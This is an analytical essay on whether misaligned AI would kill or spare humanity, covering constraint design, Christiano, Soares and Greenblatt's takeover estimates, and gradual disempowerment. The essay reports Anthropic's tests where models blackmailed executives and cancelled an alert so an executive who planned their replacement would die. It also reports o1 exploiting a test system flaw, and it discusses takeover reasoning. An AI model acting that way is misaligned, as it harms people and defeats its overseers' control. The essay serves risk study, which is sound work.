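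The wording of the constraint also matters. About 60 million people die every year, so an AI told to let nobody die would break the rule by doing nothing. To prevent deaths, it might take over hospitals and roads, and then people's diets. An AI told not to kill would have no reason to do this.

davidad's plan moves from one kind of rule toward the other. During an initial period, the system would answer only for the difference that its own actions made. After that, its score would depend on everything that happened, whoever caused it. This makes sense for a system that is supposed to protect humanity from other dangerous AIs, but it means that inaction might no longer be enough.

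Inaction can also be deadly if people already depend on the AI, as when it is flying a plane. Even "do not kill" can become something to maximize if the AI tries to be as certain as possible that it will never kill anyone, since it could always add another safeguard. A fixed threshold, such as keeping the chance of killing someone below one in a billion, lets it stop adding safeguards once it meets the threshold.

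### The rescue wish

A wish that sounds harmless can still be lethal. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't run in to save her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until it gets the outcome you specify. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photo of your mother and set it to favor outcomes in which she is far from the center of the building.

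"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" imagines a device that tries to bring about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks the device to get her far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has a regret button, and it strongly avoids any future in which someone presses that button. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it.

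Suppose you try again and forbid explosions. This time your mother falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that you could keep adding exceptions and never think of all of them. A human rescuer doesn't need the exceptions, because blowing up the building would not occur to them. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In 2024 he added a note to correct a common misreading. The story is about how much information has to go into an AI's goals, not whether the AI could understand or predict what people value.

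The conclusion is much stronger for flourishing than for survival. The lethal outcomes happen because the wish doesn't mention staying alive. Also asking for everyone at the scene to be alive and in no danger of dying from what happened would have ruled out the explosion, the fall and the beam. Most of the remaining problems concern how well your mother lives. She might have terrible burns, or a giant purple monster might carry her out and leave her traumatized. A wormhole might drop her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows. Yudkowsky also asks whether you would give up the family dog, a convicted murderer's life, or every copy and memory of a piece by Bach to save her.

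Survival has difficult cases too. He asks whether a frozen head is a person, and whether it would be worth saving your mother's head without her body. So the survival condition needs some careful definitions, but probably far less than an entire morality.

The device also has to shift the odds a lot to get such a strange result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firefighter had a 10% chance of rescuing your mother and an explosion had a one in a million chance of throwing her clear. The device would have to favor the explosion 100,000 times as strongly to make the two equally likely. Quantilizers rely on the same point.

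### Failures that kill and failures that ruin lives

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI that is ordered to keep people safe and obeys by sedating and entombing them. As long as the AI keeps them alive, it has secured their survival but destroyed almost everything else they care about. The example is often quoted as proof that simple instructions lead to doom, even though the people in it are alive.

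Other failures come from a mistaken idea of what a human is. An AI might learn the concept from people as they are today, then have to apply it to digitized minds, genetically engineered descendants or people with artificial organs. Its concept could also change as the AI learned more or rebuilt itself.

A ban on killing humans fails if the AI's concept of "human" is too narrow, because anyone it leaves out loses protection. But if the AI is ordered to keep a certain number of humans alive, the rule fails when the concept is too broad, because imitations would count toward the total. Developers could make the ban safer by defining "human" broadly, so that the AI protected all the doubtful cases, but that would make the order more dangerous.

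| Instruction | What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get my mother far from the building | Blows up the building | She dies |
| The same, but with no explosion | Lets her fall from a window | She dies |
| Get her out alive | Leaves her on a desert island | She lives, but badly |
| Keep people safe | Sedates and entombs them | They live, but lose nearly everything |
| Respect people's boundaries | Talks them into giving up control | They live, perhaps comfortably |
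| Do not kill humans ("human" is too narrow) | Kills those it no longer counts | Some or all people die |
| Keep a billion humans alive ("human" is too broad) | Replaces people with imitations | Everyone may die |
| Never expose anyone to harm without their consent | Prevents all births | Humanity dies out, though nobody is killed |

A strict ban on exposing people to harm without their consent would rule out having children, because every life includes some harm and nobody can consent to being born. An AI could therefore follow a respectable moral principle perfectly and still cause human extinction, so developers who want people to survive have to check a rule's consequences as well as its moral appeal.

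Only some of these examples count against the claim that a few constraints would keep people alive. The rescue wish fails because it leaves out survival, which is easy to add. Sedation and entombment show that survival is not enough for a good life, which supporters of constraints already accept. The mistakes about who is human are more serious because they can defeat even a rule meant only to keep people alive.

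### Why Yudkowsky thinks survival is most of the problem

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that practically all the difficulty of alignment is in building an AI that isn't certain to kill everyone. He says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some crucial engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. On this view, also securing a good future would be comparatively little extra work.

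Yudkowsky's concern is how to make a powerful AI follow the instruction "do not kill everyone." The claim can sound absurd because the instruction is so short, but there are at least three obstacles to making an AI follow it.

First, the AI has to learn the constraint. Developers can reward and correct an AI's behavior, but this does not let them choose its goals. Yudkowsky's main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. An AI that never harms anyone in training may have learned not to kill, or it may have learned to avoid what its developers would punish.

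davidad's answer is to check the policy instead of trusting the training. If the checker proves that a policy stays within the limits, it doesn't matter what the system secretly wants, as long as the model of the world is accurate and the limits are the right ones.

Second, the constraint has to hold while a very capable system searches for ways around it. If an AI is pursuing an outcome and a rule blocks the best route, the next-best route may follow the rule's wording but break its spirit. Turner's argument about the mother and her son suggests an exception, since an AI that really cared about people would not want a loophole that let it kill them. But developers would have to give it that concern, which is harder than giving it a rule.

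A commenter on davidad's plan worried about the same kind of search. His example was the task of putting two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, with no other large-scale effect on the world. The checker would have to prove that a policy very probably did this in every one of a large set of possible models. The set would need to be broad enough that at least one model would expose any hidden scheme, but not so broad that no useful policy could pass. The commenter thought that much of the difficulty lay in getting this balance right, and that any system able to find such a policy would also tend to find policies that exploit weak points in the theorem. He suggested that if the idea works, there should be a much smaller example of it working. davidad agreed and said he hoped to demonstrate one.

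Third, the constraint has to carry over to any successors an AI builds or trains. An AI with the rule "I must not kill" could obey it and still build a successor without the rule. If the rule is "nobody must be killed", the AI has to make sure that its successors obey it too, but it also has a reason to control everyone else who might kill. Developers could try a rule in between, such as making the AI responsible for the foreseeable actions of anything it builds. Even then, small failures could add up over many generations.

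These obstacles are compatible with the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which is about what rules would be enough to keep humanity safe if an AI obeyed them. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about whether anyone can make an AI obey. If developers had a reliable way to give an AI any rule they could write down, survival would be much easier to secure than flourishing, because nobody can write down what flourishing requires. Without one, the shorter list of rules needed for survival helps them much less. Soares's claim about making an AI care even a tiny bit rests on similar reasoning.

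### Tests in which a life was at stake

Tests of current language models give some evidence about whether training can produce a dependable rule against killing. In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several companies. It gave each model a goal and control of a fictional company's email, then let it discover that someone planned to replace it.

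In the most extreme test, the executive behind the plan was trapped in a server room where the low oxygen and the temperature were dangerous. An automatic alert would bring help, but the model could cancel it. Most models canceled it in at least some runs, leaving the executive to die. Anthropic deliberately made the situation artificial and stressed that it was very unlikely to occur in reality.

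A related test gave the models a chance to blackmail an executive who was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic then added explicit instructions, including one not to jeopardize human safety. These made blackmail less common but did not stop it, so the written constraints were unreliable even when the model had no need to look for a clever exception.

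It is unclear whether the models treated these situations as real. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the models misbehaved only because they recognized the situations as fictional, though a model's stated belief may not drive its behavior.

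The scenarios also left the models few good options and showed them the incriminating facts directly. Anthropic said it had seen no such behavior in real use. All the models it tested now have successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Still, the tests show that a model can learn to discuss fluently why killing is wrong without treating this as a limit on its own actions.

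## Whether a slight concern for people is enough to keep them alive

If developers can't give an AI a dependable rule against killing, people might still survive because the AI cares about them a little. Keeping them alive could take such a small share of a powerful AI's resources that a weak preference would be enough. This argument is mainly about survival, because an AI that spent a billionth of its resources on people would still decide what happened to everything else. That future could count as flourishing only if people wanted little more than safe and pleasant lives.

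### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks an AI that doesn't care about people at all would have two reasons to kill them.

One reason an AI might kill people is that it could use their resources. Plants and animals store energy, and Soares recalls an estimate that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. With that energy, the AI could develop slightly faster, and its probes might reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. The AI might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. People often reply that the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy than the biosphere. Soares answers that the AI will take the biosphere too if it yields more energy than it takes to collect.

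The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to watch them forever. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person with little more than the resources needed to keep that person alive.

Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. He accepts that an AI might keep people alive for a similar reason, but only if someone managed to make it care about them.

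### How little it costs to spare people

Christiano first complains that the post omits how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guesses the gain is between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Most of what an AI would lose by keeping people alive comes from delay. An AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by about a month, while burning the biosphere for energy would save it much less time. A month matters little if the AI's plans extend over billions of years. For example, if the AI would lose everything by waiting ten billion years, and the losses built up evenly, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion of the total.

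Christiano argues that keeping people alive would take so little that even a tiny preference about whether they live or die would matter more than the resources needed. He therefore thinks the crux is whether an AI would care even slightly, and he objects that the post doesn't address this. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or even on respecting their culture's gods when they are fairly sure those gods don't exist. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI cares a little, but not a chance as low as 10%.

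Soares replied that his post was only about indifferent AIs, and that he hadn't tried to prove that AIs would be indifferent. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he compares that concern to people's concern for nature. People who preserved the environment might change it deeply to suit their own tastes, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that preserved humanity might likewise change it so much that it was no longer humanity.

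They therefore agree that a very powerful AI that was completely indifferent to people would probably kill everyone, but they disagree about how likely such indifference is and whether an AI's slight concern would be for the people who actually exist.

### Why a large Solar System is not enough

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replies to people who think AIs would leave the Earth alone because there is so much else to use. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose that share of the light if it left a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 items, he could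 buy only about 2 billion, and there are far more possible items than that.

Some people hope that humanity could trade for its sunlight. They rely on the law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes the more productive country 26 hours of work and the other 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they exchange the surplus, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

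However, this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't compare the gains from trade with what the stronger country could gain by taking the weaker one's land. An AI might get more from using the Earth's sunlight itself than from anything people could make with it, just as feeding horses was not always profitable once there were cars.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on AIs wanting all the sunlight. He argues that they would because developers train them to solve harder and harder problems, which makes them persistent. In a hacking test in 2024, the server that OpenAI's o1 model had to attack failed to start. The model found a security gap in the test system, started a new copy of the server and made it reveal the answer. Yudkowsky also argues that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious AI. The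 hacking test is good evidence that AIs persist at assigned tasks, but much weaker evidence that they would want unlimited resources.

Yudkowsky says he is using the sunlight argument to refute only the idea that the size of the Solar System will protect people from AIs that don't care about them, so it doesn't really answer Christiano. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing their food takes much more.) An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even in a small Solar System. Similarly, Arnault would give up $77 for something he wanted, and Christiano claims that an AI would probably care at least that much about whether people live.

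### How strong the concern has to be

Suppose that an AI has total resources of 1, and that keeping people alive costs a share *c* = 10⁻⁹. The AI gives people a share *x* and keeps the rest, which it values in proportion to its size. Its concern for people has a weight *e*, and could take at least three forms:

- *Yes-or-no*: the AI cares only whether people survive. Value = (1 − *x*) + *e* if *x* is at least *c*, and 1 − *x* otherwise.
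- *Linear*: every extra resource given to people is equally valuable. Value = (1 − *x*) + *ex*.
- *Diminishing*: the first resources given to people matter most. Value = (1 − *x*) + *e* ln(1 + *x*/*c*).

If the concern is yes-or-no, the AI gains *e* and loses *c* by sparing people, so it spares them whenever *e* is greater than *c*. If the concern is linear, the AI loses 1 and gains *e* for each unit it gives away, so it gives nothing unless *e* is greater than 1. With this version of diminishing concern, the AI gives people a share *e* − *c* of what it has, up to all of it, and they survive if *e* is at least 2*c*.

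| Weight (*e*) | Yes-or-no: people get | Diminishing: people get | Linear: people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 billionth | 9 billionths | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 1 billionth | About half | Nothing |
| 2 | 1 billionth | Everything | Everything |

An AI with a linear concern could care half as much about people's resources as about its own and still let everyone die. An AI with a yes-or-no concern would spare people even if it gave that concern a weight 50 million times smaller. But it would never give them more than a billionth of its resources, however much it cared, because it cares only whether they survive. Of the forms in the table, only diminishing concern protects people at a low weight and also gives them a substantial share of resources at a moderate weight.

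Christiano's argument therefore depends on the form of the concern as well as its strength. An AI that cared only about how matter was arranged would have no special reason to keep existing people alive. People often care in a different way. Someone might want the universe to contain as much happiness as possible and still refuse to kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. Greenblatt expects that AIs could easily acquire such a concern, but he doesn't think it is guaranteed.

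The weight *e* also has to stay large enough as the AI's resources grow. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes about deaths from AI takeover imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. The commenter offered this as a case in which slight concern might save everyone, but the AI would let people die if Christiano's estimates of the resources needed to keep them alive are right. About 10²² stars are within reach, so a billionth of them is 10 trillion stars and even a trillionth is 10 billion, far more than 8 million.

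An AI that valued human survival as much as a fixed number of stars might protect people while it owned one solar system and abandon them once it could reach other galaxies. Slight concern for people is much safer if the AI always devotes a fixed share of its resources to them, as a person might always give 1% of their income to charity.

### Whether an AI would care in the right way

Christiano points to humans as the only example we have of highly intelligent minds. People spend more than a millionth of their resources on respecting the wishes of weaker creatures, although evolution never aimed at this. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well, so the pressures toward kindness might be at least as strong on them as on humans. He also thinks that a mind with many loosely connected preferences is more likely to have one that favors people, which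 could be enough if people need only a trillionth of its resources.

This is reasonable evidence against extreme confidence that AIs will be indifferent, but it comes from only one species. Humans evolved in groups whose members depended on each other, and an AI that behaves kindly in training may have learned only that kindness earns rewards.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They say that being nice 95% of the time in training doesn't make an AI 95% nice, and that giving an AI some human values differs from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with all of them at a low weight might satisfy its other desires and then use a few resources to give people a good future. But one with only some, such as a kind of curiosity and a kind of wish to preserve nature, might have no interest in such a future.

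They also consider an AI that picked up billions of preferences from its training data, including one for "free people getting what they want." They expect the AI's other preferences to distort this one. People who love nature might still want to get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to change humans.

Even without this distortion, the preference could be deadly. An AI might grant every wish within some budget of energy and matter until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. In most of their other examples, people survive but live badly, so the list is better evidence that slight concern won't make people flourish than that it won't keep them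 alive.

Christiano thinks that helping a weaker creature without killing it takes much less precision than this. If you tried to help some animals and they hated the result, you would normally try something else. An AI could ask people what they wanted, and almost everyone would ask to stay alive. Soares doubts that people care about animals in this way. He might pay $5 to give fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them develop into creatures that understand friendship, which may be kind by his standards but isn't something the fish asked for.

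Their exchange moved Soares slightly toward thinking that an AI with more or less random preferences might keep people and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them. Whether that counts as survival depends on how much of the original people is left.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that an AI could have a simpler kind of concern and respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would see no need to create humans, but it would leave them alone because they were there first, and would do the same for a planet of intelligent octopuses. Since its reason for sparing people wouldn't be that it liked them, it would have no reason to replace them with something it liked better.

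### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on all this, in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over and asks how people might die. Redwood Research published the notes, which list three causes:

- *Industrial expansion*: the AIs make the Earth unlivable, or use it for materials, because they don't care enough to avoid this.
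- *Takeover*: killing people helps AIs to gain or keep power.
- *Hostile preferences*: the AIs want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

Small motivations matter most for industrial expansion. Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks that sparing people would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of their eventual resources. Keeping people only as software might cost about a trillionth. He then estimates the chance that slight concern protects people from this cause:

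1. He gives an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it.
2. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or about a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough.
3. He also gives a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This would usually overcome the obstacles in step 2, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%.
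4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which makes survival slightly more likely.

He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. His figures for all three causes are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% of people die on average |
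| Hostile preferences | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Takeover | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

Allowing for overlap, the chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive.

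These guesses are not very stable. In a 2023 discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance of extinction at about a third. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20%.

The commenter with the example about stars accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. The commenter attributed only about 1% to preferences the AI would acquire in training and most of the rest to possible dealings with aliens. If Greenblatt's 20% chance that slight concern isn't enough stays the same, the chance that it exists and is enough falls from about 70% to between 8% and 12%.

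The commenter reasoned that developers who could give an AI a real concern for people could also have prevented a takeover, and that any trace of concern that did get through would probably lead the AI to fill its computers with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. This is a serious worry about concern that developers produce on purpose. But an AI could also have a slight concern for people and take over anyway, just as people clear forests and also pay for nature reserves. Nobody has measured how often training produces such concern, so the gap between 85% and 10–15% mostly reflects different intuitions about machine minds.

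*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* comes closer to Greenblatt's conclusion. It argues that people will probably survive without much control over the future, because AIs will endorse human welfare at least slightly and can easily spare the matter and computing power people need. On this view, most of the remaining danger comes before the AIs are secure and highly advanced.

### When sparing people costs more

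A patient AI with no serious rivals would need to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. In other circumstances it could need to give up far more, and a slight concern for people might then be too weak.

**Impatience.** Greenblatt considers an AI that would lose more than a millionth of what it values if it were delayed by a month. That takes very little impatience. An AI that valued each year just 0.0012% less than the year before would lose about a millionth, and at 1% a year it would lose close to a thousandth. But impatient AIs are also less likely to attempt a takeover, because the gains would be worth less to them by the time they won, and they are more likely to accept a deal with people.

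**Races between AIs.** Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is a conflict between powerful AIs. A few days' delay barely affects the total resources available to the AIs, but it could decide which one gets most of them. Suppose that protecting people would lower an AI's expected share from 50% to 45%. That loss is 5% of all the resources, or 50 million times a billionth of them.

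The AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing to slow down together. If they couldn't agree, the ones that ignored people might outcompete the rest, and slight concern could disappear even if it was common at first. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, slight concern is more likely to keep people alive than in Christiano's scenario, provided the winning AI has it.

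During a takeover, an AI that isn't yet secure could gain a lot by killing people. Suppose killing most of humanity would raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.1%, and it gets nothing if it fails. The increase is worth a thousandth of all the resources it hopes to win, which is a million times the resources needed to spare people later. Only a motivation that Greenblatt would call large could outweigh that gain.

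Christiano expects weaker AIs to be especially dangerous because they might carry out threats to make people give in, or be unable to make sure people are harmless without killing them. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one could benefit from something like a pandemic.

However, mass killing can also hurt an AI's chances of taking over. It might lose human allies it still needed, or provoke a response it couldn't yet survive. A takeover could also kill most people without causing extinction. Once the AI was secure, sparing the survivors would again require little sacrifice, and a slight concern for them might be enough to save them.

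Greenblatt thinks it is possible but unlikely that an AI with a slight concern for people would never get around to keeping them alive. People and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take almost no resources. An AI that was reorganizing the whole planet would have a better chance of fitting in one more small task.

### Preferences that work against people

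If a tiny preference for keeping people alive can save them, as Christiano argues, then a tiny preference for something else could kill them. An AI might especially want to turn the Earth into a giant data center, or it might dislike humans. Its training would give it many examples of people to form preferences about, and some of those preferences could be unpleasant.

Greenblatt thinks active hostility is unlikely, because he expects an AI that thought carefully about its values to settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive today. An AI with plans for the Earth would not have to kill people either, since it could move them elsewhere using very few resources. He sees threats as another possible danger. An AI might harm people to pressure someone else who cared about them, or because it was paid to, and he thinks the results could be worse than death.

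The possibility that an AI would prefer an improved version of humans is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require hostility. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 10⁻⁸ to the existence of humanlike beings, and that either keeping real people alive or building designed replacements would take a billionth of its resources. If it likes the replacements even slightly more, it will build them and let the real people die. Existing people are safe from this only if the AI cares about them in particular, or about what they want.

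### Reasons to spare people without caring about them

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a greedy AI that is stronger than people but might still cooperate with them out of self-interest. The AI has to choose between trading with people and stealing from them. It trades if people can credibly punish theft. If they can't, they may still be able to threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave nothing worth stealing. A patient AI would then pay in advance for the goods it wanted, and both sides would be better off. People do worse as their position weakens, for example when they have no means of punishing the AI and no way to leave.

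This could protect people while an AI still needed what they made, which might include part of the dangerous period before the AI was secure. After that, as Soares objects, a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use the material to build better trading partners.

An AI that expected to meet aliens might also preserve humans, or detailed scans of their brains, in case the aliens wanted to buy them. Soares considers this plausible, but he thinks most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and sold the scans. The commenter who doubted slight concern also doubted that many aliens would pay, because they would have to regret the loss of humans in particular so much that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for it.

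Christiano mentions the stranger possibility that a civilization that kept control of its AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to spare people. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth 1% of its resources would have an expected value of 10⁻⁸ of those resources, ten times what it would need to spare people. But this works only if such civilizations exist, want to help and think helping is worth the resources. One reader of Soares's post called relying on aliens a last resort, because whether they help hardly depends on anything people do now.

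## Survival in a diminished world

An AI that cared about people only slightly might keep them alive and take everything else. The survivors' lives could range from captivity to luxury. All of these outcomes count as survival, so the size of the survival target depends partly on how likely they are and how long they last.

### What people keep and what they lose

An AI whose only goal was human survival might keep a small group of people alive in a shelter. They would still have their memories, their languages and each other, but they would lose the Earth, most other species and perhaps most of the people they had known. They could not repair the shelter or leave it without the AI's help.

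People could lose control in two ways and still keep the Earth. An AI might seize power but accept a slower start to keep the planet habitable, or people might hand over decisions to AIs one at a time. Either way, people might still farm, marry and hold elections, but no election would let them change what the AIs built in space or shut down an AI they feared.

To arrange comfortable lives for people, an AI would also have to care what they wanted. In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) gives a moderate chance that AIs would leave humanity alive with a trivial share of the reachable universe. He thinks people in such a world could have autonomy, very long lives, protection from destroying themselves, and tools for becoming far more intelligent. Withholding these would save the AIs almost no resources.

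One commenter found this too hopeful, because humans have exterminated or enslaved other species for thousands of years, and most farm animals today live in misery. Nesov replied that farm animals suffer because they are useful, whereas people would be of no use to a superintelligence. This is a fair answer for an AI that wants nothing from people, but an AI that wanted their approval might keep them in whatever conditions produced the most approval.

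It is hard to say exactly when people have lost control, a problem David Manheim raised in reply to GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*. One test is whether something would happen if all of humanity chose it. People already fail a weaker version of this test, because a majority in a liberal democracy that wants a company to turn off a data center can't reliably make it happen. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a more useful standard, under which people have meaningful control if their institutions let them shape the important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can meet this standard without supervising everything an AI does.

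### Existential catastrophes that kill nobody

Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that could destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes futures in which humanity survives but loses almost all of what it could have had. In Nesov's example, AIs leave people the Solar System and take the 4 billion galaxies he thinks are reachable (Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number at 20 billion). Nesov counts this as an existential catastrophe, though many people would not call it doom.

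A commenter pointed out that AIs are also Earth-originating intelligent life. Under Bostrom's definition, then, the loss of human control might not be a catastrophe if AIs filled the galaxies with something wonderful, but it would be if they filled them with paperclips, even if people lived happily on Earth.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and an unrecoverable dystopia. A dystopia keeps civilization intact but locks it into a terrible form "with little or no value". A permanent shelter would probably count as a dystopia, but a comfortable world might not, unless one compares it with everything people could have achieved.

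Ord also distinguishes three kinds of dystopia: those nobody wants, those some people enforce, and those most people want. People could create the last kind while fully in control of their AIs. A commenter on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* worried that people would ask their AIs to make their moral beliefs permanent to impress their own group, much as some people in the past avoided talking to skeptics. Another commenter was more hopeful, arguing that most bad values come from mistakes people would correct after more thought.

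Definitions also differ on what people must lose for a catastrophe to count as existential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether it should be potential or expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 50% chance of a wonderful future, and a takeover reduces it to 1%. That future is still possible, so on a strict reading they have kept their potential, but they have lost 98% of the expected value. On the expected-value definition, a world can be an existential catastrophe even if people might one day escape from it.

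Some writers go further and describe a loss of control as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues say AI "destroys humanity" if it causes extinction, near-extinction or a loss of people's ability to control their own destiny. Yet they also mention AIs that take over world government "but otherwise leave humans to flourish". A claim that AI is likely to destroy humanity therefore may not mean that people die. In a reply, *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that Cappelen and colleagues never explain how conflict between people and AIs would lead to destruction. Nation-states also have long-term goals, favor some people over others and fight, but that alone is a poor reason to expect them to destroy humanity.

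### Whether survival makes the rest likely

One commenter in the *Considerations* discussion described full alignment as a tiny target surrounded by near misses, in which an AI has learned enough about human values to keep people alive but has missed something essential. The commenter expected most futures with survivors to be near misses and to contain a great deal of suffering. If so, many ways of securing survival would lead to something worse than extinction.

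Another commenter replied with an argument from Bayes' theorem. People always survive if alignment succeeds, and almost never survive if it fails, so the fact that they have survived is strong evidence that it succeeded. In terms of odds:

odds of full alignment, given survival = odds of full alignment ÷ chance that people survive if it fails

The two commenters disagreed about both numbers on the right. These invented values show how much depends on them:

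| Chance of full alignment | Chance that people survive if it fails | Chance of full alignment, given survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 75% | 25% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 75% | 1% |

The commenter who used Bayes' theorem expected failed alignment to produce either an AI that pursues some proxy, such as keeping its reward signal on, or one with completely alien goals. Either would usually lead to a universe without people, because a "person" is complicated to specify and neither kind of goal would be firmly connected to it. But if Greenblatt is right that humanity survives about three in four takeovers, the second column should be closer to 75%, and survival is only weak evidence that the future is good.

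A commenter on Nesov's post made the related argument that an AI that leaves people the Solar System has decided this is the best use of that matter, so its values can't be fully alien and it will probably do broadly good things elsewhere. This would be convincing if sparing people required a large sacrifice. If it takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, the decision shows only that the AI values sparing people slightly more than it values that billionth.

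If the Bayesian argument is right, AIs will rarely end up in the near-miss zone, and developers who secure survival will usually have secured most of human flourishing too. If near misses are common, survival is an easier target than flourishing but much less valuable.

### How institutions could stop serving people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Bales describes a takeover as involving AIs seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any seizure. They also make this argument in a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

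They start from the fact that institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. People can withhold what they provide, so institutions have some reason to treat them well. Once AIs do nearly everything better and more cheaply, that reason weakens in several areas at once:

- *The economy*: AIs replace workers and then managers, so people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions.
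- *Culture*: AIs produce most of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to die out. That limit disappears when people's work no longer matters.
- *The state*: a government that gets its revenue and its administration from AIs can work efficiently without paying attention to its citizens.

Losses in one area make losses in the others worse. People with less money have less influence over politics, and a government that no longer needs them has less reason to protect their income. Each step might seem sensible to whoever takes it, and no AI has to plan the result.

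People might not notice how much control they had lost, because they could still be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year while people's share of it shrinks by 10% a year. After 50 years they would hold only half a percent of the world's resources but be about 47 times as rich as when they started.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

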